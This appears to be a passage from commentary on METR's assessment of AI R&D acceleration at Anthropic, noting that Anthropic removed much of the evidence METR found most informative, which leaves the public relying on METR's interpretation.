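Outsiders can't check this judgement very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI research, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's reading of evidence that METR said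 had several plausible interpretations.
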